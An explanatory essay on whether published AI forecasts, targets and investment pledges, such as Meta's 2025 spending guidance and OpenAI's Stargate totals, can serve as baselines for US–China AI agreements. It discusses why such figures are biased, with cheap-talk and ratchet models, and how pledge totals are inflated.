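# Can published AI forecasts and investment pledges support international agreements?

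## What AI projections are, and what agreements would use them for

An AI projection is any published statement about a future quantity connected with AI, such as the money a company will spend on data centers, the computing power a country will have, or the abilities of future systems. Companies give projections to investors, customers and regulators, and governments put them into national strategies and summit communiqués. Negotiators of an international agreement that governs AI several years ahead have to assume something about these quantities, and published projections are the obvious source. Whether they are good enough for this depends partly on what kind of statement each one is.

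One short announcement can contain several kinds of projection. On January 24, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted a paragraph on Facebook saying he expected the company's AI assistant to serve more than a billion people in 2025. He said Meta would bring roughly a gigawatt of computing online that year and end it with more than 1.3 million graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. He also said Meta was building a data center of more than two gigawatts and planned to invest $60–65 billion that year. He made these statements in much the same tone, but they commit him to very different things.

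The figure of a billion users is a forecast, a statement of what the speaker expects to happen. Meta can try to attract users, but they decide whether the forecast comes true. A forecaster should sincerely expect what he predicts and have some grounds for it. If too few people use the product, he was wrong, but he has not broken a promise. Anyone trying to show that he never believed the figure would need to see his private correspondence.

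The figure of 1.3 million processors seems more like a target, which is something a government or company aims for whether or not it expects to get there. Whoever sets a target commits to trying to reach it. Some managers deliberately set targets slightly out of reach to hurry their staff and suppliers, so missing one is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Zuckerberg's announcement of the two-gigawatt site was a pledge, a public promise to spend or build. How binding a pledge is depends on whether a contract backs it, and announcements tend to omit that. If the client cancels, a construction firm with a signed contract can claim damages, but a reader of the announcement cannot. The same question applies to the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate venture three days earlier.

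The $60–65 billion is capital-expenditure guidance, a listed company's statement to investors of what it expects to spend on buildings and equipment in a given year. Meta repeated the range with its quarterly results five days after the post. The company largely controls whether its forecast comes true. American securities law shields most such statements from investors' lawsuits if the company marks them as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings, so missing the range carries little legal risk. But the company revisits the figure every quarter and publishes its actual spending in audited accounts after the year ends. Outsiders can therefore check guidance against actual spending within about a year, which they can rarely do with a pledge that runs to 2030.

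### The units

Zuckerberg counted in dollars, gigawatts and chips, and nobody can turn one of these into another without an assumption.

Dollar figures measure what a company spends in a period on land, buildings and cooling as well as chips. A billion dollars also buys more computing than it did a few years earlier.

The size of a data center is measured in watts. IT power is what the computers draw, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling. If a site draws one gigawatt, and cooling and other losses use a quarter as much as the computers do, the IT power is 800 megawatts. Announcements often give a figure without specifying which of the two it is. They also tend to give announced capacity, which is the planned size. This can be far from operating capacity, the part that has power and is running now.

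Chip generations differ in performance, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, that would supply the same computing power. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in AI training. Including its share of the server, it draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so the 800 megawatts above would run about 600,000 of them. Converting by arithmetic speed leaves out other differences between chips. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one H100 because it does arithmetic at the same speed, even though it has much more memory, which helps it run large models faster.

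A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. It serves to count the work that goes into training a model. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent of their top speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 7,800,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Proposals to cap the size of training runs usually express the limit in floating-point operations. Most people worry about capability, which has no unit of its own, so forecasters use test scores as a substitute.

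### Four uses in an agreement

Negotiators can set a limit as a percentage of a projected level. In 2015, before the Paris climate conference, South Korea promised to hold its 2030 emissions 37 percent below business as usual, which its government projected at 850.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That projection was the baseline, the level from which the promise was measured, and it left an allowance of 0.63 × 850.6, or about 536 million tonnes. Each extra tonne in the projection would have added 0.63 of a tonne to the allowance. An AI agreement on this pattern might allow a country 80 percent of the H100-equivalents it would have in 2029 without the agreement, so negotiators would need a projection of that number.

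A state can also trade a pledge for something of value. The package that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled in Washington in September 2026 comes close to an example, although it concerns coal. The Korea Times (2026), in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, reported easier tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and said that China "plans to import" at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. According to CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House statement said China had agreed to import it. A negotiator who gave up tariffs in return would want to know whether China had made a pledge, as "agreed" implies, or only set a target, as "plans" implies. The Chinese state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the tariff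 arrangement but doesn't mention coal.

With AI, the thing of value would more likely be chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance and treats chip transfers as one family of possible agreements. It finds that the main limit on these agreements is whether the receiving state can credibly show that it will not turn the chips against the sender. In return for the chips, the sender therefore gets a promise about future conduct, and it has to judge the risk before the chips leave.

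Projections can also fix the date or event at which a duty begins. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will meet it. In the second case, the developer's own plan for a training run triggers the duty, possibly before the run has finished. A threshold for reporting AI incidents needs no projection, because an incident has already happened by the time anyone reports it. The US and China would need such a threshold for the channel they want for warning each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges AI companies to report serious incidents, and that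 the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A treaty that sets a calendar date, such as "inspections start in 2029", does depend on a projection, because its drafters have to guess what AI systems will be able to do by then.

The last use, which comes before any text is drafted, is judging whether a rival is far enough ahead or behind for a deal to be worthwhile. A lead in AI is implicitly a projection, since "a year ahead" means that the other side would need a year to reach the leader's current position. Trump told reporters in September that the US led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. He concluded that he should keep American technology closed, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who runs the talks with China, had drawn a different conclusion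 in May. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think there would be any AI discussions if China were in front.

So the same estimate of a country's lead can be a reason both to hold talks and to share nothing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the US has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. On his account, the size of the gap matters less than whether the side that is behind expects it to last.

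### Where diplomacy stands

The US and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry confirmed that they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the US (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's state visit followed within days. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Xinhua listed the same items but described the talks as an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would require using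 the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Bessent described the aims more fully on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*).

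Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The main AI result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quoted the commitment as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The evidence for this commitment is mostly Bessent's account. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz that compared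 the two accounts. The same report raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

It is hard to tell whether either leader wants anything stricter. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story in Mint, cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. But VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

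聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave November 27 as the confirmed date of the next US–China AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have published results from it by early December. In mid-November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. On December 1, China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

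The September package has figures for tariffs and coal, but neither government has announced an agreed numerical limit on AI, such as a ceiling on chips, power, training FLOP or spending, or a duty to declare what it has. Of the four uses, only the judgment about who is ahead visibly shapes AI policy between the two countries today. That judgment rests on figures that officials give to reporters without showing how they got them.

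### Verifying a fact and supporting a projection

If the two governments did write numbers down, some would describe the present and others the future, and this would determine what an inspector could do with them. A declaration is a figure that a party formally reports under an agreement. Verification means checking that figure against evidence the declaring party does not control. Harack and colleagues define verification more broadly, as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, but both definitions concern what a state has done or is doing. They note that satellites and intelligence services can already show the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power without its consent. What the computers are calculating is much harder to see from outside. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today, but could after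 about five years of serious effort. The first part of that judgment can be tested now, while the second is a forecast.

The same division applies to Zuckerberg's post. In January 2025, an inspector with access to Meta's data centers could have counted the processors in them. To judge the 1.3 million that Zuckerberg announced for December, the inspector could have checked leading indicators, which are things observable today that show what capacity can exist later. These include purchase orders, grid connections and foundations for planned halls. Depending on what the inspector found, the figure would have become much more believable or less so. But no one could have verified it before December, because Meta could still have cancelled orders and suppliers could still have delivered late.

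## Why published figures are bent, and in which direction

Nobody can verify a projection when it is published, but negotiators can consider why it might be wrong. Suppose a government projects five million H100-equivalents for 2029 and ends up with three million. Its officials may have known the figure was too high and published it to attract investors. They may have believed it. Or they may have made an honest guess, as thirty other governments did, and newspapers reported theirs because it was the largest.

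Researchers call deliberate misstatement of this sort strategic misrepresentation, and sincere overestimation of one's own plans optimism bias. In the case of the thirty governments, the bias comes from selection. The boldest plans get announced and reported, so the figures people see are higher than the average of all figures.

Lying, sincere optimism and selection need different remedies. A penalty may deter a liar, but a sincere optimist doesn't expect to face one. Showing the optimist how similar plans turned out might help, but a liar already knows the figure is wrong. Neither remedy addresses selection, because no speaker has done anything wrong. To correct for it, the listener has to find the figures that nobody reported.

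### Telling the causes apart

Much of the evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's studies of large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the cost estimated at the time of the decision to build with the final cost for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion. The final cost was higher in 86 percent of the projects, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Overruns averaged about 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

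Flyvbjerg and his co-authors then asked why the estimates were usually too low. If the estimators had made honest mistakes, their figures should have been too high about as often as too low. If they had lacked good methods or experience, the estimates should have improved over the seventy years that the data cover, and they didn't. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also rejected optimism, because they found it hard to believe that a whole profession could go on fooling itself for decades. That left deliberate underestimation. American cities have a motive for it because they compete for limited federal transit grants, and a city with a candid estimate may lose the money to a city with a lower one.

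This argument works by elimination, and its weak step is ruling out optimism. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo disputed that step in 2003, replying that people often fail to learn from their own mistakes or anyone else's. Flyvbjerg reports in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) that he and Kahneman later agreed in private discussions that both causes operate and that the mix depends on pressure. Someone estimating a small job that no senior person cares about is probably just optimistic. When a minister or chief executive insists on a project, misrepresentation is likely to dominate, though optimism is still present. By this account, AI data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars are high-pressure projects. But the 2002 data were about transport infrastructure, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that nobody then knew whether private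 projects did better or worse than public ones.

Some forecasters have admitted to misrepresentation. Officials, consultants and planners who had worked on transit projects told Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost figures and raised the passenger figures for a project that a local politician wanted. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his sample was small. In a British study described in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), planners also explained how underestimation works. Forecasters seldom name optimism as a main cause when researchers ask why their forecasts went wrong, but *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) concedes that they may be unaware of their own optimism.

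The first cost estimate for NASA's Apollo program looks like sincere optimism. Engineers estimated $10 billion, and administrators objected that this assumed everything would work. The engineers went up to $13 billion. The administrators raised that to $20 billion, got it through Congress, and, on Flyvbjerg's account, delivered the program on budget. They corrected the estimate because they wanted a figure that would hold, and they didn't need to catch the engineers lying to do so.

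Selective reporting can produce large errors even when the underlying projections are unbiased. Suppose a hundred companies each plan a data center that will in fact reach one gigawatt. Their projections are honest and average one gigawatt, with a standard deviation of 0.3 gigawatts. If journalists report only the ten largest projections, those ten will average about 1.5 gigawatts. Once the data centers are built, readers will conclude that the industry overstates by half, although its average projection was correct.

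This also complicates the construction evidence. The sample contains only completed projects, and a project with a low cost estimate is more likely to go ahead. Flyvbjerg himself says that the projects that look best on paper get built, and that these are the ones whose estimates err most in their favor. He attributes this to optimism and misrepresentation, but chance errors in honest estimates would have the same effect. The 2002 study considered technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, but not selection. Some of the 28 percent may therefore come from the way governments choose projects, and the data can't show how much.

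Internal documents are the best evidence that an AI projection was misrepresented, because they can show that the speaker had a different figure from the one he published, but outsiders rarely see them. The next best evidence is that a party's figures run high when a high figure helps it and low when a low figure helps it. Optimism can't fully explain that pattern, because an optimist overestimates his plans whoever is listening. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a hint of this. Road estimates were closer to the final cost than rail estimates, and they speculated that this was because American states get most of their federal road money by formula and don't have to compete for it. To detect selection, an analyst needs every projection made at the time, including the ones that attracted no attention. If the full set is right on average and only the famous ones are too high, selection is enough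 to explain the errors.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

A listener can still learn something from a speaker she knows is biased. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much she can learn from cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false.

In their model, a speaker who knows a true value sends a message to a listener who does not. She then picks a number, such as an estimate to plan with or an allowance to grant. In the standard case, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants her number to match the true value, and her loss is the square of the gap. The speaker wants her number to be a bit higher than the true value, say by 0.05, and his loss is the square of its distance from that point. Both know this setup.

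Exact figures can't be credible here. If the listener believed the speaker's figure, a speaker whose true value was 0.50 would say 0.55. If she subtracted 0.05 from his figure, he would say 0.60. He would inflate his figure to offset any correction, so exact claims carry no information.

Broad claims can be credible. Suppose he says only "low", "middle" or "high", and she responds to each with the midpoint of the range it stands for. He will use the words honestly if a speaker exactly on the boundary between two ranges is indifferent between them. From this condition, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives a simple rule: each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, that is 0.2. If the lowest range has length x, then

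x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x ≈ 0.133.

"Low" therefore covers 0 to 0.133, "middle" covers 0.133 to 0.467, and "high" covers 0.467 to 1. The listener responds with 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733, respectively. A speaker whose true value is 0.467, the boundary between "middle" and "high", wants her to pick 0.517. "Middle" leads her to pick 0.300 and "high" leads her to pick 0.733. Both are 0.217 away from what he wants, so he has no reason to prefer either.

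A fourth range would not fit, because the increments alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the length of the whole line. A speaker with this bias can therefore credibly use at most three messages. A larger bias allows fewer. Even two ranges require a bias below 0.25, and at 0.25 or above the only credible message is that the value lies between 0 and 1, which the listener already knew.

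Suppose a country could have anywhere up to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and wants others to believe it will have half a million more than it expects. If it credibly claims a low number, listeners can place it within a range of 1.3 million. If it claims a high number, it could have anywhere from 4.7 million to 10 million. The highest claims are the least informative because every speaker is tempted to make them.

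The pattern reverses for a country that wants to look smaller than it is. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), a set of lecture slides from Columbia, solves the case of a speaker who wants a lower number than the listener does. With a bias of the same size, the boundaries fall at 0.533 and 0.867, so low claims cover the widest range and convey the least information. A low declaration from a country that fears a limit therefore deserves as much suspicion as a high one from a country seeking investors.

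Three vague words still cut the listener's typical error from 0.29 to 0.13. But vagueness also hurts the speaker. If he could bind himself to report exact, truthful figures, his loss would always be 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. With the three words it averages 0.0184, more than seven times as much. So a speaker with a small bias has a selfish reason to accept inspections, since they would let him be believed.

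The basic model leaves out several things that matter between governments, including repeated dealings and reputation. When dealings are repeated, a listener can threaten to ignore a speaker for good if she catches him exaggerating. But the threat is weakened because ignoring him would also deprive her of information, so both would gain from agreeing to start again. Reputation can make forecasts more or less accurate. A forecaster who wants people to consult him again has a reason to be accurate, but if they judge him before the outcome is known, he also has a reason to shade his figure towards what they already expect from a well-informed person.

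The model also has no checks, even partial ones. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, false messages hurt the speaker, for example because random audits can lead to penalties. The basic model also has only one informed speaker. Wolitzky shows that when two speakers know the truth, the listener can sometimes learn all of it by comparing their reports, provided that she can respond to a disagreement in a way that both of them dislike. A chip seller and its customer both know how many chips changed hands, and they may have different reasons to misstate the number.

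Finally, the listener in the model knows which way the speaker is biased. With AI figures, that is often the hard part.

### Who gains from which figure

The direction in which a figure is bent depends on who is speaking, about what, and to whom. Velikodny (2026), in the New York State Bar Association article *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames competitive pressure for companies' exaggerated claims about their AI. The same company might prefer to give a regulator a low figure because, under the EU's AI Act, for example, a lower projection of training FLOP can delay a developer's extra duties.

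| Speaker | Gains from a high figure | Gains from a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Investors, staff and customers; priority with suppliers of chips and power | Spending guidance it can beat; fewer duties under rules that depend on training FLOP; less local opposition to its power use |
| Chip seller | A higher share price; customers who order early because they fear a shortage | Less scrutiny of its sales to countries under export controls |
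| Host government, where the data centers would stand | Investment and votes; a better chance of winning national grants | Consent from residents, when the figure is for electricity, water or public cost |
| Rival government | Prestige and deterrence; a larger allowance, if limits start from projections | Concealment; less reason for others to tighten export controls |
| Military | A larger budget, when the figure is for an adversary's strength | Secrecy, when the figure is for its own strength |
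| Safety advocate | Urgency, when the figure is for the speed of AI progress | A stronger case for limits, when the figure is for what they would cost |

Only the host government's row is based on measured behavior, that of cities competing for transit grants, and this evidence is about railways, not AI. The other rows are inferred from the speakers' interests, so they describe temptations that a speaker may resist. The military row does have a precedent in the American claims of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s.

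Hardly anyone in the table gains from an accurate figure, except perhaps the bodies that fund or oversee projects. But *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* reports that Britain's transport and finance ministries had little success getting realistic appraisals, though new rules against bias might change that.

### When the incentive reverses

An agreement can move a party from one column of the table to the other. In the earlier example, the limit is 80 percent of a country's projected H100-equivalents. A country that expects five million and reports that figure gets an allowance of four million. If it projects seven million instead and the others accept the figure, it gets 5.6 million, which is more than it planned to have, so the limit doesn't restrain it. Nobody can later prove that the country would not have had the extra two million chips, because the agreement has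 changed what it builds.

Once the limit applies, the same country gains from reporting a low figure. If it has built six million against an allowance of 5.6 million, it will be tempted to leave 400,000 out of its declaration. Oil exporters have faced both temptations, because reporting larger reserves could raise their quotas, while the production they reported counted against those quotas.

Export controls also give a buyer who needs a license reasons to understate both the chips it already has and any military work it does. Its government can play down domestic progress so that the other side sees no need to tighten the controls, or exaggerate that progress to suggest that the controls have failed. The choice depends on how it expects the other side to react.

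A party can switch from high figures to low ones without publishing a false number, by changing what it counts. Suppose a country has announced a site with a facility power of one gigawatt and an IT power of 800 megawatts. While the baseline is under negotiation, it reports facility power. After the limit takes effect, it reports only the IT power in operation, which is 480 megawatts if 60 percent of the computers are running. Both figures are accurate, but the second is less than half the first.

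Such a reversal would also be good evidence about motive, because sincere optimism does not turn into pessimism on the day a treaty takes effect. But the evidence would come only after the other parties had accepted the baseline.

### The ratchet effect

Parties also have a reason to understate when current results determine future targets. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) notes that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. An enterprise that does well this year therefore has to weigh its reward against a harder target later. The textbook example is Soviet planning. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target for the following years, so its manager had less reason to make an effort now.

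An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a manager earns one dollar for each unit above the target and loses one for each unit below it, and the planner moves next year's target halfway towards this year's result. If she makes one extra unit this year and then returns to her normal output, she gains a dollar now, but her target is 0.5 units higher next year, 0.25 the year after, then 0.125, and so on. If she values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, the later losses come to about 82 cents, so the extra unit earns her about 18 cents. If she valued future money as highly as today's, it would earn her nothing.

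An AI agreement with regular reviews would create the same problem. If a country ends the first period 20 percent below its limit and reviewers respond by lowering the limit, the country would have done better to use up its allowance, or to report that it had. A company that reports how quickly and cheaply it met a safety requirement may be inviting a stricter one. Reviewers need honest reports of success, but this rule discourages them. If reviewers also turn a party's own projections into targets, the party will learn to project modestly.

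Competition weakens the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition in the labor market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. A likely reason is that productive workers who are treated this way can move to another firm. States in an AI agreement would mostly be in the position of workers without competing employers. A country that dislikes its new limit can leave, but it usually can't join a rival treaty with better terms.

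### What the law restrains

American securities law is one of the few bodies of law that deals directly with projections, and it mostly protects the people who make them. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements in the U.S. Code explicitly covers projections of capital expenditure, along with revenue forecasts and management's plans. A company sued by investors has two main defenses under the safe harbor: that it labeled the statement as forward-looking and gave adequate warnings, or that the investors failed to prove the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The statute joins these defenses with the word "or", and some courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect even a speaker who did know. The safe harbor also imposes no duty to update a projection that has become outdated.

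The protection applies only in private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can still bring a case. It covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in an initial public offering. A private company, as OpenAI was when it announced Stargate in January 2025, can't rely on the protection.

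For a negotiator, the larger gap is that these laws protect people who buy and sell securities. They give no legal claim to a foreign government that made a concession because it believed a company's pledge. They also give no one a remedy against a government that publishes an AI target it never expected to reach.

Regulators and prosecutors have been much tougher on false statements about what AI does now. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia of Toronto and Global Predictions of San Francisco, over what Fortune (2024) called "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning to predict which companies were about to succeed. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm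 Quinn Emanuel.

Individuals can go to prison. The SEC alleged that the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, fabricated results for AI software meant to detect fraud. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. In April 2025 prosecutors indicted Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human intervention. According to the government, the automation rate was "effectively zero" and contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first of this kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, so courts have barely tested how far liability extends.

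In these cases, investigators could compare a claim with what the product was doing at the time. If Saniger had told investors that his app still needed human help but would work without it by 2028, prosecutors would have had to show that he never believed the forecast. A company therefore takes less legal risk by exaggerating its forecasts than by exaggerating what its product does now.

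## Investment pledges: how the totals are made and what gets built

Companies usually announce an investment pledge as a single total, such as $500 billion or 10 gigawatts. Even if the company is honest, the total can be far larger than the amount anyone has signed a contract to spend, because it can combine items that differ in how certain they are, when they will happen and who will pay.

### How a total grows

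Companies can enlarge a total most easily by quoting the maximum they might build. Stargate, the venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building American data centers for OpenAI's use, announced five new sites in September 2025. OpenAI (2025) described an agreement with Oracle for "up to 4.5 gigawatts", a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts near the existing site in Abilene, Texas, and two sites that "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts". A maximum doesn't commit the company to any particular amount below it. Adding several maximums together also assumes that every project reaches full size. If five projects each have a 70 percent chance of doing so, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will is about 17 percent.

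Companies also combine several years of planned spending into one total. OpenAI valued its Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, which averages about $60 billion a year. In the same announcement, it put Stargate's investment at more than $400 billion over three years. The Oracle sites are part of Stargate, so adding the two sums would count some of the money twice.

Some totals rest on letters of intent, which record what two parties hope to agree and usually bind neither of them to the main terms. OpenAI and Nvidia announced such a letter the day before OpenAI named its five sites. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that it could not be sure of reaching a definitive agreement. Some of the Nvidia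 systems could go into Stargate buildings, so the letter's 10 gigawatts and Stargate's 10 gigawatts may partly overlap.

The total reported for a pledge can include projects that began before it. OpenAI's figure of "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" in September 2025 included the main Abilene site, where construction had begun in mid-2024, before Stargate existed. It also included continuing projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. OpenAI listed these openly, but they mean that not all of the 7 gigawatts resulted from the January pledge. The listed parts also add up to more than the total. The three Oracle sites and the Abilene expansion could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts and the two SoftBank sites 1.5, which makes more than 7 even without the main Abilene site or CoreWeave. OpenAI may have discounted the less certain parts, or mixed IT power with facility power.

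Rented buildings can also be counted twice. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the site, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. SB Energy could count the construction cost as its investment, and OpenAI could count twenty years of rent. But the rent pays for the construction, so adding the two figures would count the buildings twice. Renting space in an existing data center adds no building. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reported that Nscale, a British data center company, has leased space in Slough, Norway, Iceland and North Carolina. If a company counts space like this towards a national pledge, only the equipment inside is new.

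That equipment is often imported. Nscale's planned data center in Loughton, Essex, would have started with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) gives its cost as £2 billion. On the rough assumption that each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the chips would come to about £870 million, more than two-fifths of the investment. Most of that money would leave Britain. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) explains that economists subtract imported equipment when they calculate GDP, because GDP measures domestic output. For an agreement about computing, the chips count in full wherever they were made, so a pledge can overstate the benefit to the local economy and still be a fair guide to a country's future computing power.

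Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the Ohio campus, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the value of the leases. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms, based on Nvidia's regulatory filing. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia will generally cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling the building. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but may not be able to if it is insolvent. In return, Nvidia gets a place to sell its products, and each generation of equipment at the site could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue, according to DataCenterNews.

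Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion. It takes effect for each of the nine buildings when that building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to qualify in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Its exposure then rises to the cap and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reported in November that all of Nvidia's guarantees together could cost it at most $118 billion, and that it had not yet paid anything. Adding the $105 billion to the cost of the campus would again count the same buildings twice.

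A guarantee makes a pledge firmer because a wealthy company has to pay if the tenant fails. But a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both Nvidia and OpenAI, so Nvidia would be weakest when SB Energy most needed its guarantee.

### Stargate

In January 2025 the Stargate partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. By September, OpenAI was calling this a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" and expected to secure all of it by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. A company can secure a gigawatt by obtaining a site and signing some agreements, and the computers may be installed years later.

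Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images and public documents, surveyed the American sites in April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven:

| Site | Projected facility power | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | About 0.3 GW operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Roof going onto the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work |
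| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work on the first building |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, no large data center visible |

The projected capacities total a little over 9 gigawatts. About 3 percent of that was running, after Epoch halved its earlier estimate for Abilene.

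Some or all of the apparent growth from "nearly 7" gigawatts in September to "over 9" in April may come from a change of unit. Epoch counts facility power, while the companies report a mixture of facility power and IT power. The developer of the Shackelford County site gives its size as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole site. If all of OpenAI's 7 gigawatts had been IT power, the same conversion would give about 10.

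OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the neighboring 900-megawatt site with the same developer, Crusoe, so the United States will probably still get the capacity. Such a switch would hardly affect an agreement that set limits by country, but one that set limits by company would have to reassign 900 megawatts.

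In September 2025, OpenAI said the data center at Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 gigawatts by March 2027. Seven months later, Epoch found cleared land at Lordstown and a local ban on future data centers, and it expected the Milam County site to be complete only at the end of 2028. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028, and that the group halted planned data centers in Britain and Norway.

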